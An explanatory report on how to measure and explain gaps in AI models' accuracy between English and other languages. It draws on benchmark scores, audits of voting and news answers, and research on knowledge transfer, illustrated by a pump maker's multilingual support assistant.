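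The search found more than 6,000 pairs in 16 languages, at a cost of about $0.05 each in most languages. The researchers gave the pairs to ten models, including GPT-4o. The models answered nearly all the questions correctly in English, but most lost more than half their accuracy in the other languages. *New method reveals major cross-lingual gaps in language models* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where the lead researchers worked, reports that most models performed 50% worse than in English. That figure is true of the selected questions but overstates the average gap, because the search kept only pairs on which models did badly in the other language.

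Keeping only the questions that an assistant answers correctly in English but wrongly in another language can create a false accuracy gap. Suppose an assistant answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly in English and 900 in Swahili, and its errors in the two languages are independent. It will then answer about 90 questions correctly in English but wrongly in Swahili, and about 90 the other way round. On a test of only the first 90, its accuracy is 100% in English and 0% in Swahili.

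The results of Xu and colleagues contain evidence of the same effect. When they translated the original questions without adding anything, no pairs met their criterion in Chinese, Japanese, French or German. Their search produced between 13 and 59 pairs per 100 original questions in those languages. GPT-4o's accuracy on the Chinese pairs was about 30% lower than in English. When they added GPT-4o to the panel that selected the questions, the drop grew to 58%.

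Such a search also collects mistranslations, because models may answer a question correctly in English but get a faulty translation of it wrong. Xu and colleagues had people check their pairs, and most of the translations were accurate. The pump maker could use the method to find weak spots and have a speaker of the language check each pair. It should leave these questions out when it calculates the gap.

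### A procedure for technical manuals

The pump maker can build its main test set from its own documents. An editor picks passages at random from each type of document, including those first written in Spanish, and writes a question for each passage that the passage answers. The question should describe the technician's problem without copying the passage's wording. Otherwise the English question will repeat words from the English manual, which its translations cannot do, and the search will do better in English than it would for real users.

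The editor records the passage along with the answer and its original language, so that the auditor can check whether the search found the passage.

The next step is to write a glossary of part names and on-screen labels, which should contain the words technicians use, even when these are English. Medical experts who worked on *HealMed* similarly noted that clinicians keep many English terms in Thai because no standard translation exists. The glossary may also need regional entries. For example, a mechanical seal is usually a *sello mecánico* in Latin America and a *cierre mecánico* in Spain. Questions should reproduce labels exactly as they appear on the pump's display.

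Two speakers of each language then translate every question separately, compare their versions and agree on one. At least one of them should know pumps. This takes longer than having one person check the other's translation, but is more likely to expose an ambiguity in the original. The three questions below show what can go wrong.

| Question | Answer | Language of the source | Glossary entry |
|---|---|---|---|
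| Which seal fits the HV-40, and to what torque do I tighten the seal's bolts? | S-118, 25 N·m | English, with a Spanish translation | *Seal* and *torque* stay in English in Swahili |
| The display shows LOW FLOW. What do I check first? | That the inlet valve is fully open | English only | LOW FLOW stays in English, the display's only language |
| At 3,500 metres above sea level, how far above the water can I install the HV-40? | At most 3 metres | Spanish only | *Altitud* is height above the sea, *altura* is height above the water |

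The first question originally ended "to what torque do I tighten its bolts?" One translator took "its" to refer to the seal and the other to the pump, whose bolts need a different torque. The editor therefore corrected the English as well as the translations. Machine translation might have rendered "seal" as *muhuri*, the word for an official stamp. A wrong answer would then have counted as evidence of an accuracy gap, although no mechanic would have asked the question that way.

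In the second question, translating LOW FLOW into Arabic would create a label that does not appear on the pump. The third comes from the Peruvian distributor's notice, so a bad translation would make the English result worse. *Altura* can also mean altitude, and a careless translator might ask in English for the greatest altitude at which the pump can run. Because the notice exists only in Spanish, the auditor should report questions like this separately from those based on English manuals.

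Finally, the company adds a sample of naturally worded questions, for example by showing technicians a photograph of the leaking seal or the display and asking what they would type. A Spanish speaker might write "q sello lleva la hv40 y a cuanto lo aprieto" (what seal does the hv40 take and how tight do I do it), and a Swahili speaker "pampu inaonyesha low flow nifanyeje" (the pump shows low flow what do I do). Some Arabic speakers will spell the "low flow" label in Arabic letters. Several people should respond to each picture in every language, including English, so that one person's habits don't decide the result. The auditor discards messages that ask for something else, then compares the accuracy gap between languages on the natural messages with the gap on the polished ones.

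Software companies can start from existing material. *A High-Quality Multilingual Dataset for Structured Documentation Translation* (Hashimoto, Buschiazzo and colleagues, 2020) presents a collection of online help pages for a large business software platform, which professionals translated from English into 16 languages. The collection has around 100,000 matching pieces of text for each pair of languages. Tags mark on-screen labels such as menu names, which makes it easier to compile a glossary. Because most pages exist in all 17 languages, an auditor can choose at random which language version of each page the assistant may search. An editor still has to write the questions, and the collection does not cover Arabic or Swahili. It has been public since 2020, so a model may have been trained on the pages and could answer from memory even when the search fails.

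## Measuring how large the gaps are in 2026

Two measurements published in 2026 differ widely on how well AI models perform in Spanish compared with English. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, one current model's Spanish score was 99.8% of its English score. On questions that US voters might ask, two free models gave complete and accurate answers 23 percentage points less often in Spanish than in English. Both results can be right, because the measurements covered different models and different tasks.

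### Scores from model developers

Anthropic publishes its Claude models' scores in 14 languages besides English on Global-MMLU, the translated version of the MMLU knowledge test. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score. The last two columns of this selection come from an earlier version of Anthropic's page.

| Query language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 4.5 (earlier) | Haiku 4.5 (earlier) |
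|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Arabic | 99.6% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 92.5% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% | 91.1% | 78.3% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 96.3% | 93.6% | 87.0% | 79.7% | 52.7% |

The choice of model affects accuracy far more in some languages than in others. The small model, Haiku 5.5, scores 1.7 points below the strongest, Fable 5.2, in Spanish and 11.5 points below it in Yoruba. An operator who compares the two only in Spanish could easily conclude that the cheaper model is good enough for all users.

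Scores in low-resource languages have risen quickly. The larger models in the earlier table scored between 76% and 80% in Yoruba, and even the small current model scores higher than all of them in Yoruba and Swahili. The two tables are not strictly comparable, because the earlier scores come from a different translated set of MMLU questions. For Swahili, this difference probably matters little, since both sets use the same professional translation.

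The current figures describe favourable conditions. Anthropic ran the models at maximum effort, which lets them reason at length before answering, but an operator may well choose a lower setting to save time and money. The scores also exclude questions that safety filters blocked or that went unanswered, up to 1.7% for each score, even though a blocked question is a failure for the user. If 1.7% of Fable 5.2's questions were excluded in Yoruba and none in English, counting them as wrong would lower its Yoruba score from 98.5% to 96.8% and more than double the gap.

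Multiple choice narrows the measured gap further. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer gets a quarter of those guesses right. Anthropic reports only ratios, and Haiku 5.5's score in Yoruba is 87% of its score in English. If it answered 90% of the questions correctly in English, it answered 78% correctly in Yoruba. After correcting for lucky guesses, it would know 87% of the answers in English and 71% in Yoruba, which makes its knowledge in Yoruba 82% of its knowledge in English. The model can also get full marks without writing any Yoruba.

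Independent scores show similarly small gaps in widely spoken languages. Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark Compare Leading LLMs by Language* covers 16 languages and uses Global-MMLU-Lite, a shorter version of the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 95 in English and 94 in Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and French. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also scores 95 in English, but 92 in Hindi. Gemini's average over all 16 languages is 93, but its score in one of them could still be much lower.

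Comparable figures for GPT-6 and Gemini 4, the newest models from OpenAI and Google, are hard to find. Artificial Analysis's top-five lists contain only earlier models. The benchmark table on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 page has no multilingual test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives only an overall score for each health test, not scores by language. Operators should not assume that Anthropic's percentages apply to these models.

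### Voting questions in English and Spanish

Results on open questions are much more worrying. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested the default free models of six developers on elections in ten US states for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which works against extremism and disinformation. For each state they wrote 15 questions an ordinary voter might ask, such as whether someone else can return their ballot, and five leading questions built on false or disputed claims. They asked every model all 20 questions once in English and once in Spanish, with web search on, and collected 2,400 answers in June 2026.

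To grade the ordinary questions, the researchers listed everything a voter would need to know, including deadlines and exceptions, and checked the list against official sources. A language model then flagged possible errors and omissions in each answer, and seven analysts made the final judgement, classing each answer as complete and accurate, correct but incomplete or unclear, outdated, or false. An answer counted as incomplete if following it could lead a voter to miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

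| Model | Complete and accurate in English | Complete and accurate in Spanish | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | 60–64% | more than 20 points |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 50% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 63% | 40% | 23 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% | 23 points |
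| All six | 71% | 55% | 16 points |

Assistants that did well in English did not always do well in Spanish. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked second in English but lost about twice as many points in Spanish as Grok, which had scored far lower in English.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as a failure. About 64% of the 16-point loss came from Spanish answers that were correct but left out something the voter needed. If only outdated or false statements count, the failure rate was 12% in English and 18% in Spanish, a gap of 6 points. The Spanish answers left out details even though they were as long as the English ones or longer. Literal translation also made some of them confusing, for instance by mixing up polling places and county election offices.

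The gap almost disappeared on the leading questions, where the models rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues based these questions on well-known controversies that journalists and fact-checkers had already covered at length. The standard was also easier to meet, because an answer could count as a rejection without including every deadline and exception.

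Graders can create a false gap by being stricter in one language. To check for this, the analysts compared all 300 answers to the 25 questions where the English and Spanish grades differed most. This is a good way to find false gaps, but it would miss cases where a lenient grader gave a poor Spanish answer the same mark as a good English one.

The figures for single models are less certain than the overall result. Each model answered 150 ordinary questions per language, so GPT-5.5's 7-point gap is a difference of 11 questions, and a second run might have changed it. But all six models did worse in Spanish, which is unlikely to be chance. The researchers picked states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, so error rates are probably lower in the rest of the country.

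The audit also did not test exactly what voters use. The researchers queried five of the six models through the developers' programming interfaces, which may lack the consumer apps' instructions and election safeguards. For Meta's model, they typed every question into the actual chatbot by hand.

In 2024, two nonprofit newsrooms, Proof News and Factchequeado, asked several leading models about voting and also found more errors in Spanish than in English. More than half of the Spanish answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones. The rates in ISD's audit were much lower, at 18% and 12%, but its questions and grading were different, so the drop is only a rough sign of progress.

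### News questions in 14 languages

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers a much wider range of languages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out the study with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions. Four broadcasters asked in English, and the other 18 translated the questions into their own languages. Journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sources, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

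In the EBU's study, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The rate ranged from 26% in the best set of answers to 67% in the worst, so problems were common in every language. The EBU states that it did not design the study to compare countries or languages, so the results don't establish that the 41-point difference is a language gap, or that the assistants served all languages equally badly.

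There were 23 sets of about 120 answers each, including two graded by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, one in Finnish and one in Swedish. If the true rate were 45% everywhere and the answers were independent, chance would typically spread 23 such sets over about 18 percentage points. The actual spread was more than twice that. Something other than chance probably differed between the sets, but the study's design can't show whether it was the language.

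Each broadcaster's own journalists graded its answers, so low scores for Lithuanian, for example, could mean that the assistants answered badly in Lithuanian or that the Lithuanian journalists graded strictly. The organisers tried to prevent this with shared instructions, examples and checks, but they accept that grading probably still differed between newsrooms. Nine of the 14 languages had only one newsroom, so the effect of its strictness can't be separated from the effect of the language. English had four, in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, and comparing them would give some idea of how much newsrooms differ when the language stays the same.

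The questions also differed slightly between broadcasters. Each began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, so an assistant could do worse for one broadcaster because that broadcaster's website was harder to search. Georgia's GPB noticed that most answers relied on English-language summaries despite this request. In one example, ChatGPT's French answer to Radio-Canada described Donald Trump's trade war as aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity's Dutch answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT described it as aimed mainly at the European Union. The two answers differed in language, country and assistant, and any of these could explain why the descriptions differed.

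The study may hide a gap that matters to the pump maker. The organisers chose stories that as many of the broadcasters as possible had covered, so there were usually sources in the language of the question, whereas a technician who writes in Swahili has no manual in that language.

Links to sources allow a fairer comparison, because a program can count them without judging quality. Assistants were significantly more likely to include at least one direct link when they answered in English. In ISD's audit, about 3% of the English answers to the leading questions had no linked source, compared with one in six of the Spanish ones. Users who write in other languages may therefore find it harder to check an answer, even when it is as accurate as the English one.

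Measuring a language gap in news answers would require bilingual journalists to grade the same assistant's answers to each question in both languages, asked from the same location. Yle's two sets of answers come closest, since one organisation was responsible for both. But each set has only about 120 answers, so a difference of less than about 13 percentage points could be chance.

### Why the figures differ

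The contrast between the multiple-choice test and the voting audit is clearest in Anthropic's Sonnet models. On the multiple-choice test, Sonnet 4.5's Spanish score was 98.2% of its English score, and Sonnet 5.5's was 99.0%. In the voting audit, Sonnet 4.6, which came between them, gave voters complete and accurate answers 64% of the time in English and 50% in Spanish, so its Spanish rate was 78% of its English rate.

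**Multiple choice and open answers.** Much of this contrast probably comes from the form of the questions. When ISD asked whether people could vote by mail in each state, 77% of the English answers were complete and accurate, but only 42% of the Spanish ones were. Most of the loss in Spanish came from answers that left out details such as who qualifies or when to apply. A yes-or-no multiple-choice version might have shown no gap, because a model can pick the right option without mentioning those details.

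The breadth of a question also affects what the answers leave out. In Utah, voters must write four digits of an identification number on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers across both languages mentioned the signature check. When it asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check. A test of narrow questions can therefore miss omissions that users encounter when they ask broad ones.

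Model size clearly matters within Anthropic's range, most of all in Swahili and Yoruba. Its effect is harder to judge across developers because they often keep size secret, but price is a rough substitute. Among the five models that ISD reached through APIs, GPT-5.5 was the most expensive, at 17.5 cents per answer, and gave complete and accurate answers 86% of the time across both languages combined. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the cheapest, at 1.7 cents, and did so 51% of the time. Five models are too few to separate the effect of price from other differences between them.

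The evidence on reasoning effort is thinner. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Opus 4.5 both with and without reasoning. The non-reasoning version ranks higher in English, Spanish and Hindi, but the reasoning version has the higher average over all 16 languages. It must therefore score higher in some of the others, although the differences are small and could be noise. In ISD's audit, neither response time nor the number of tokens was significantly related to accuracy. None of these results shows how much of its high Yoruba score Fable 5.2 would keep at a lower effort setting. Operators can measure the effect of effort in their own languages by running the same questions at two settings.

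**Stable and changing facts.** Questions about changing facts produce more errors, but it is less clear that they widen the gap between languages. In the EBU's study, journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup and in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. These rates combine all languages. In ISD's audit, five of the six models gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters to correct a signature problem, and all six gave outdated advice on undated mail ballots in Pennsylvania in at least one language.

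ISD did not find wider language gaps in the states where models made more errors, as would be expected if changing rules were the main cause of the gap. In Pennsylvania, 82% of English answers were complete and accurate, the highest share among the states tested, but the share in Spanish was 25 percentage points lower.

Web search can supply current facts, but only if the model uses it. In ISD's audit, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were. The researchers think the model probably did not search in these cases. An operator who tests with search switched on should therefore record, for each language, whether the assistant searched.

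The pump maker has questions of both kinds. The torque for a seal is a single figure that rarely changes, so if the search finds the right page, the gap may be as small as on a knowledge test. "How do I replace the seal on the HV-40?" is closer to the voting questions, because a good answer has many steps and leaving one out can be dangerous. The company should report the two kinds separately and grade each procedural answer against a list of required steps.

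## Finding the cause: missing knowledge, unstable answers or failed expression

An operator who has measured a gap has to find its cause before deciding what to repair. The search may have failed, or the model may have answered from memory, less accurately in one language than in another. Researchers disagree about why a model recalls a fact when asked in English but not in Swahili.

A model may answer a question in Swahili incorrectly because it lacks the knowledge. Either it never learned the fact, or it learned it from English text in a form it cannot retrieve when asked in Swahili. A rival explanation is that the model can retrieve the fact in Swahili but with less confidence, so its answers vary from one attempt to the next. A third possibility is that it finds the right answer internally but fails to express it in the user's language.

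Asking the same question many times helps to separate these causes. If the answers are merely unstable, the most common one will still be right. If the model lacks the fact, or makes the same mistake every time it expresses the fact, the most common answer will be wrong.

### Facts recorded in only one language

A model trained on the same fact in English and in Hindi can answer in both languages without transferring any knowledge between them. Testing the rival accounts therefore requires facts that probably appeared in the model's training data in only one language, such as the name of the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) took such facts from Wikipedia, sampling articles in each of 12 languages that had at least 100 views in 2023 and no counterpart in the other 11. Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from the opening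 sentences of each article. Annotators then removed general-knowledge questions, added details that a foreign reader would need, and corrected the translations into the other 11 languages. This produced 384 questions, or 4,608 with the translations.

Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best of the eight models that Goldman and colleagues tested, answered correctly in both the language of the original article (the *source language*) and the language of the translation 41.6% of the time. When it was right in the source language, it was also right in the other language 65.0% of the time. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, larger models knew more facts, but the share of those facts that they also got right in another language almost stopped rising at 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

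The test assumes that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia is also rare in the rest of that language's training text. If this is wrong, the model may have learned the fact in both languages, and the measured loss rate will be too low.

Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller model, increasingly strong hints. Its share of questions answered correctly in both languages was 34.5% without a hint, 41.4% when the prompt named the source language, and 47.4% when it also gave the article's title. With the source text itself in the prompt, the share rose to 94.3%. They conclude that the model has more trouble retrieving knowledge across languages than processing it. But part of the last jump occurred because the text also supplied facts that the model could not recall in any language. Without hints, it was right only about 55% of the time even in the source language.

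Poor reading comprehension can also cause errors. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) found that all five models it tested did worse in some languages even when the prompt contained the evidence, so missing knowledge can't explain that part of the gap.

Some facts seem to be missing from models altogether. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) calls a question "knowledge-dark" if a group of 23 models does no better than chance on it in both English and the local language. Among countries with many questions in the test, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of such questions. One likely reason is that the people and things involved are rarely mentioned in training text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) cites earlier research showing that models recall facts better when their subjects are mentioned often, and that even large models have difficulty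 with rarely mentioned ones.

### Unstable answers

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, which they revised in June 2026, argue that instability explains most of the gap. In their model of the problem, each candidate answer i has a score zᵢ, and the probability that the language model gives that answer is

exp(α × zᵢ) / (sum of exp(α × zⱼ) over all candidate answers)

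The scores determine the order of the answers, and α determines how much the top answer stands out. An *unbiased* error lowers α without changing the scores, so the distribution flattens but the same answer still ranks first. A *biased* error changes the scores so that a different answer ranks first.

Suppose a model has learned the HV-40's torque from English text, and its scores are 3 for 25 N·m, 1 for 30 N·m and 0 for 40 N·m. In English, α is 1. The table shows what happens in Swahili if α falls to one third, and what happens if α stays at 1 but the scores become 1, 0 and 3.

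| Answer | English | Swahili, unbiased error | Swahili, biased error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 N·m (correct) | 84% | 53% | 11% |
| 30 N·m | 11% | 27% | 4% |
| 40 N·m | 4% | 20% | 84% |

With the unbiased error, a single answer in Swahili is right 53% of the time, 31 points below English. The majority answer from ten attempts is right about 78% of the time in Swahili and over 99% of the time in English, which narrows the gap to about 22 points. With fifty attempts, the gap is about 2 points. With the biased error, voting widens the gap, because the correct answer almost never wins in Swahili.

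The same model of the problem predicts that the gap will be small wherever the language model is nearly certain in the source language. If the top answer has probability c there, its probability in the other language after an unbiased error is at least

1 / (1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − c)/c)^γ)

where m is the number of possible answers and γ is α in the other language divided by α in the source language. With three answers and γ at one third, a certainty of 84% in English guarantees at least 52% in Swahili, and a certainty of 99.9% guarantees at least 86%.

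To test these predictions, Piratla and colleagues put each question to five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, ten times in every language. The questions came from ECLeKTic and a version of MMLU with answer options in a mixture of languages. As they combined more answers, the results in the source language and the other languages moved closer together. Agreement was also higher on questions where the model was more certain in the source language, as the formula predicts.

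They estimate that errors are unbiased in about 90% of cases on ECLeKTic and 95% on the mixed-language test. These are shares of all questions, including those where the model's answers already matched across languages, so they don't mean that 90% to 95% of wrong answers come from instability. For example, if answers already matched on 80 questions out of 100 and voting brought 10 more into line, the estimate would be 90%, although voting had resolved only half of the mismatches.

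On ECLeKTic, the estimate also depends on embeddings, which may place two different dates close together. Piratla and colleagues therefore ran a stricter check on questions whose answer is a year, which a program can compare exactly. After ten votes, the gap in accuracy was no longer statistically significant for three of four models. But the check covered only about 70 of the original questions, so it could have missed a moderate gap. Some of the errors that remained after voting came from the test itself, such as a Chinese translation that turned the name of a festival, Rock Basement, into "Rock Cellar".

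Piratla and colleagues also tried showing the model several translations of a question at once and asking for a single answer. None of the added translations used the source language's script, so they could not reveal a name's original spelling. The table shows the share of ECLeKTic items that each model answered correctly in both languages, which Piratla and colleagues call the transfer score. The loss rates can be calculated from these scores and the models' accuracy in the source language.

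| Model | Transfer score, question alone | With five translated copies | Loss rate, question alone | With five translated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2 | 45.3 | 33% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3 | 55.6 | 24% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 32.5 | 28% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 54.8 | 21% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7 | 35.7 | 47% | 31% |

DeepSeek-R1's large gain is partly a general improvement, since its accuracy in the source language also rose, from 44.3% to 51.4%. On questions from Hebrew or Indonesian articles, GPT-5's score fell with the method, from 38.5 to 36.6 when the query language was English or Chinese, and from 46.6 to 31.0 when it was Hebrew or Indonesian. These groups contain few questions, but the drops suggest that the average gain may not apply to every language. The copies were also human-checked translations, which a working assistant would not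 have.

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) likewise found that drawing on several languages while answering improved recall in every model it tested, so the models could reach some facts they had failed to give when asked in one language. These gains do not explain why confidence falls, a question Piratla and colleagues leave open.

### Answers that the model holds but does not express

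Researchers who can inspect a model's internal numbers can check whether it held the right answer before producing a wrong one. A model processes text in a series of steps called layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The last step, the *read-out*, converts the final list into a choice of words. A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to predict something, such as whether a claim is true, from the numbers at one layer. If the probe is right when the model's answer is wrong, the information was present but did not reach the output.

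Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, used probes to divide the gap into knowledge that models had not encoded and knowledge they had encoded but not expressed. They asked eight models whether each of 1,500 claims was true or false. Every claim existed in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. They scored each claim by how strongly the model favored the word TRUE over FALSE.

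The results are AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) values. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the model's cutoff between true and false, so a general tendency to answer FALSE in one language doesn't lower it.

The models averaged 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages, a gap of 0.046 before rounding. The probes reached 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages, so 0.026 of the gap came from information that the models had encoded less well in those languages. The models' own verdicts scored 0.066 below the probes in English and 0.086 below them in the other languages. The difference, 0.021, came from information that the models had encoded but not expressed.

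Ahmad and colleagues explain the second part with a toy example, in which two numbers represent each claim and the read-out uses only the first. In English, two true claims are at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two false ones are at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the first number separates them perfectly. In Arabic, the true claims are at (4, 7) and (6, 7), and the false ones are at (4, 3) and (6, 3). The first number is now 4 or 6 whether the claim is true or false, so the read-out does no better than chance. A probe would still separate them, because the second number is 7 for true claims and 3 for false ones.

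Moving and turning the Arabic points makes the read-out work again. Subtracting their average, (5, 5), moves (4, 7) to (−1, 2). A quarter turn clockwise then takes it to (2, 1), the same point as the English version of the claim. The other three claims also match their English counterparts after these two steps.

In a real model, each list has thousands of numbers. The method, called RoSh, uses 750 of the claims to calculate the rotation that best matches each language to English, and applies it at three layers. On the other 750 claims, it reduced the average gap from 0.046 to 0.011. Reversing the rotation recovers the original numbers exactly, so the rotation cannot add information about a claim. The improvement therefore supports the view that the information was already there. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the rotation from mismatched pairs of claims, the scores fell far below those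 of the unmodified models.

The averages hide large differences between models. The gap was 0.116 for Llama-3B and 0.130 for Mistral-7B, the two smallest, but averaged only about 0.02 for the other six. Failed expression accounted for most of Llama-3B's gap (0.087), but only 0.001 of Llama-70B's gap of 0.014. Llama-3B did worst in Arabic, with a score of 0.523.

The size of each part is also somewhat uncertain. In their summary, Ahmad and colleagues report an average score of 0.861 for DeepSeek-67B in the seven other languages, but the individual scores they list average 0.830. With the lower figure, the overall gap would be about 0.050 and the unexpressed part about 0.025. Two thirds of the claims concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages, so the split may differ for technical facts.

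*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) locates a failure of expression in a model's last layers. The researchers translated the numbers at each layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. When LLaMA2 received the question "What is the capital of Canada?" in Chinese, the middle layers favoured "Ottawa", in English. In the last layers, where the model switches to the language of the reply, the Chinese word for Toronto ranked above it. Replacing the last layers with a simple formula fitted to correct answers raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2, and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM, a much smaller model.

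A model can also find the right answer but give it in the wrong language. *PolyFact* (2026) reports this as a common failure of OLMo-2, a model trained mainly on English, in other languages that use the Latin script. Auditors should record such replies separately, because simply marking them wrong would understate what the model knows.

### Names, scripts and tokens

Names of people and places are a weak point because their written form can change completely from one script to another. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) compares five models' results on ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo, controlling for how well each model reads each language and for differences in difficulty between sets of questions. Accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the query language and the source language shared a script. After controlling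 for script as well, it made no significant difference whether the two languages were related or even the same.

Supplying the name in its original form helps, though studies differ on how much. Piratla and colleagues put the original names into the translated questions, which closed 60% to 70% of the gap in Gemini 2.0 models. Bandarkar and colleagues instead inserted the name at the start of the model's reasoning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 points when they matched. The original difference between these two groups of questions was 6 to 7 points, and inserting the name removed about 40% of it in the largest Qwen3 model and 7% in GLM-4.5-Air.

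Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, added the English name in brackets after the name in the query language. Accuracy rose from 51% to 58% in the smallest of Google's multilingual Gemma models, from 73% to 76% in the largest, and from 43% to 56% in the largest OLMo-2 model. Liu and colleagues also report that models rarely recalled a fact in two languages unless they could translate at least one of the names in it. This is weaker evidence, because most of the models could translate at least one name in over 90% of all the facts, including those they recalled inconsistently.

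Models may have trouble with names in unfamiliar scripts because tokenizers cut them into more pieces. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Pravin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of names for the same person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym. With questions in Marathi, the model Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the pairs in Latin script but only 8.5% in Devanagari, Marathi's usual script. The Devanagari names took about three times as many tokens. Using a program to respell them in Latin letters cut the number of tokens by a third to a half but did not reliably improve recognition. Using the familiar Latin spelling did restore it, which suggests that familiarity mattered more than the number of tokens for these names.

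Much of the failure also came from the model's threshold for answering "yes". It gave matching pairs higher scores than non-matching ones, but still answered "no" to nearly all of them. When Gopal and colleagues added the same number to every score, the average of its accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs rose from 52.5% to 87.9%.

A faulty tokenizer can create a false accuracy gap between languages. Ahmad and colleagues first ran DeepSeek-67B with a tokenizer that deleted all non-Latin text, so the model received identical empty prompts in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Its Chinese score rose from 0.501 to 0.855 after they fixed the fault. Anyone who runs a model on their own computers should convert a few test questions into tokens and back to check that the text comes back intact.

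### Where the accounts conflict

Piratla and colleagues attribute most of the gap to unstable answers, while Ahmad and colleagues trace more than half of it to knowledge that models encode less well. Both findings may reflect the same weakness. If a model encodes the right answer only weakly, a probe would score lower and the model's answers would vary more, but a majority vote could still recover the right one.

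The late-layer failure is harder to reconcile with the claim that most errors are unbiased. If the last layers favour Toronto over Ottawa, the model will usually give the same wrong answer when the user repeats the question. A model whose threshold for "yes" is too high will also usually repeat its wrong answer. But the evidence for these failures comes from smaller models than those Piratla and colleagues tested, and failed expression nearly vanished with increasing size in the Llama models that Ahmad and colleagues examined.

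| Study | Models | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman and colleagues | Eight, from 7 billion parameters to Gemini 2.0 Pro | 12 |
| Piratla and colleagues | Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 | The same 12 |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Eight, 3 to 70 billion parameters | 8 |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA2 (7 billion) and BLOOM (0.56 billion) | 12 and 7 |
| Liu and colleagues | Twelve, 1 to 13 billion | 17 |
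| Bandarkar and colleagues | Five reasoning models, 30 to 235 billion | 12 and 31 |
| Gopal and colleagues | Five, 2 to 24 billion | Marathi, Hindi, Malayalam and English |

None of these studies covers the newest models, such as GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Swahili is missing from ECLeKTic, from the claims Ahmad and colleagues used and from the facts Wang and Liu used. Piratla and colleagues warn that their analysis may apply only to languages with enough training text. Missing knowledge could therefore matter more for the pump maker's Swahili-speaking users than the 90% estimate suggests.

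### Tests that need no access to the model's internals

Most operators rent a model and can't probe its internals, but they can change the question and measure how the accuracy gap changes. The pump maker could choose 200 pump questions with short answers, switch off the document search and ask each question ten times in English and ten times in Swahili. Each attempt should start a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

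The auditor should keep the model's usual settings. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero makes answers more stable but can make the model repeat the same wrong answer. Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when an Indian organisation was founded. At the default temperature its answers averaged 1991.7, close to the correct 1992, but at zero it always answered 1986.

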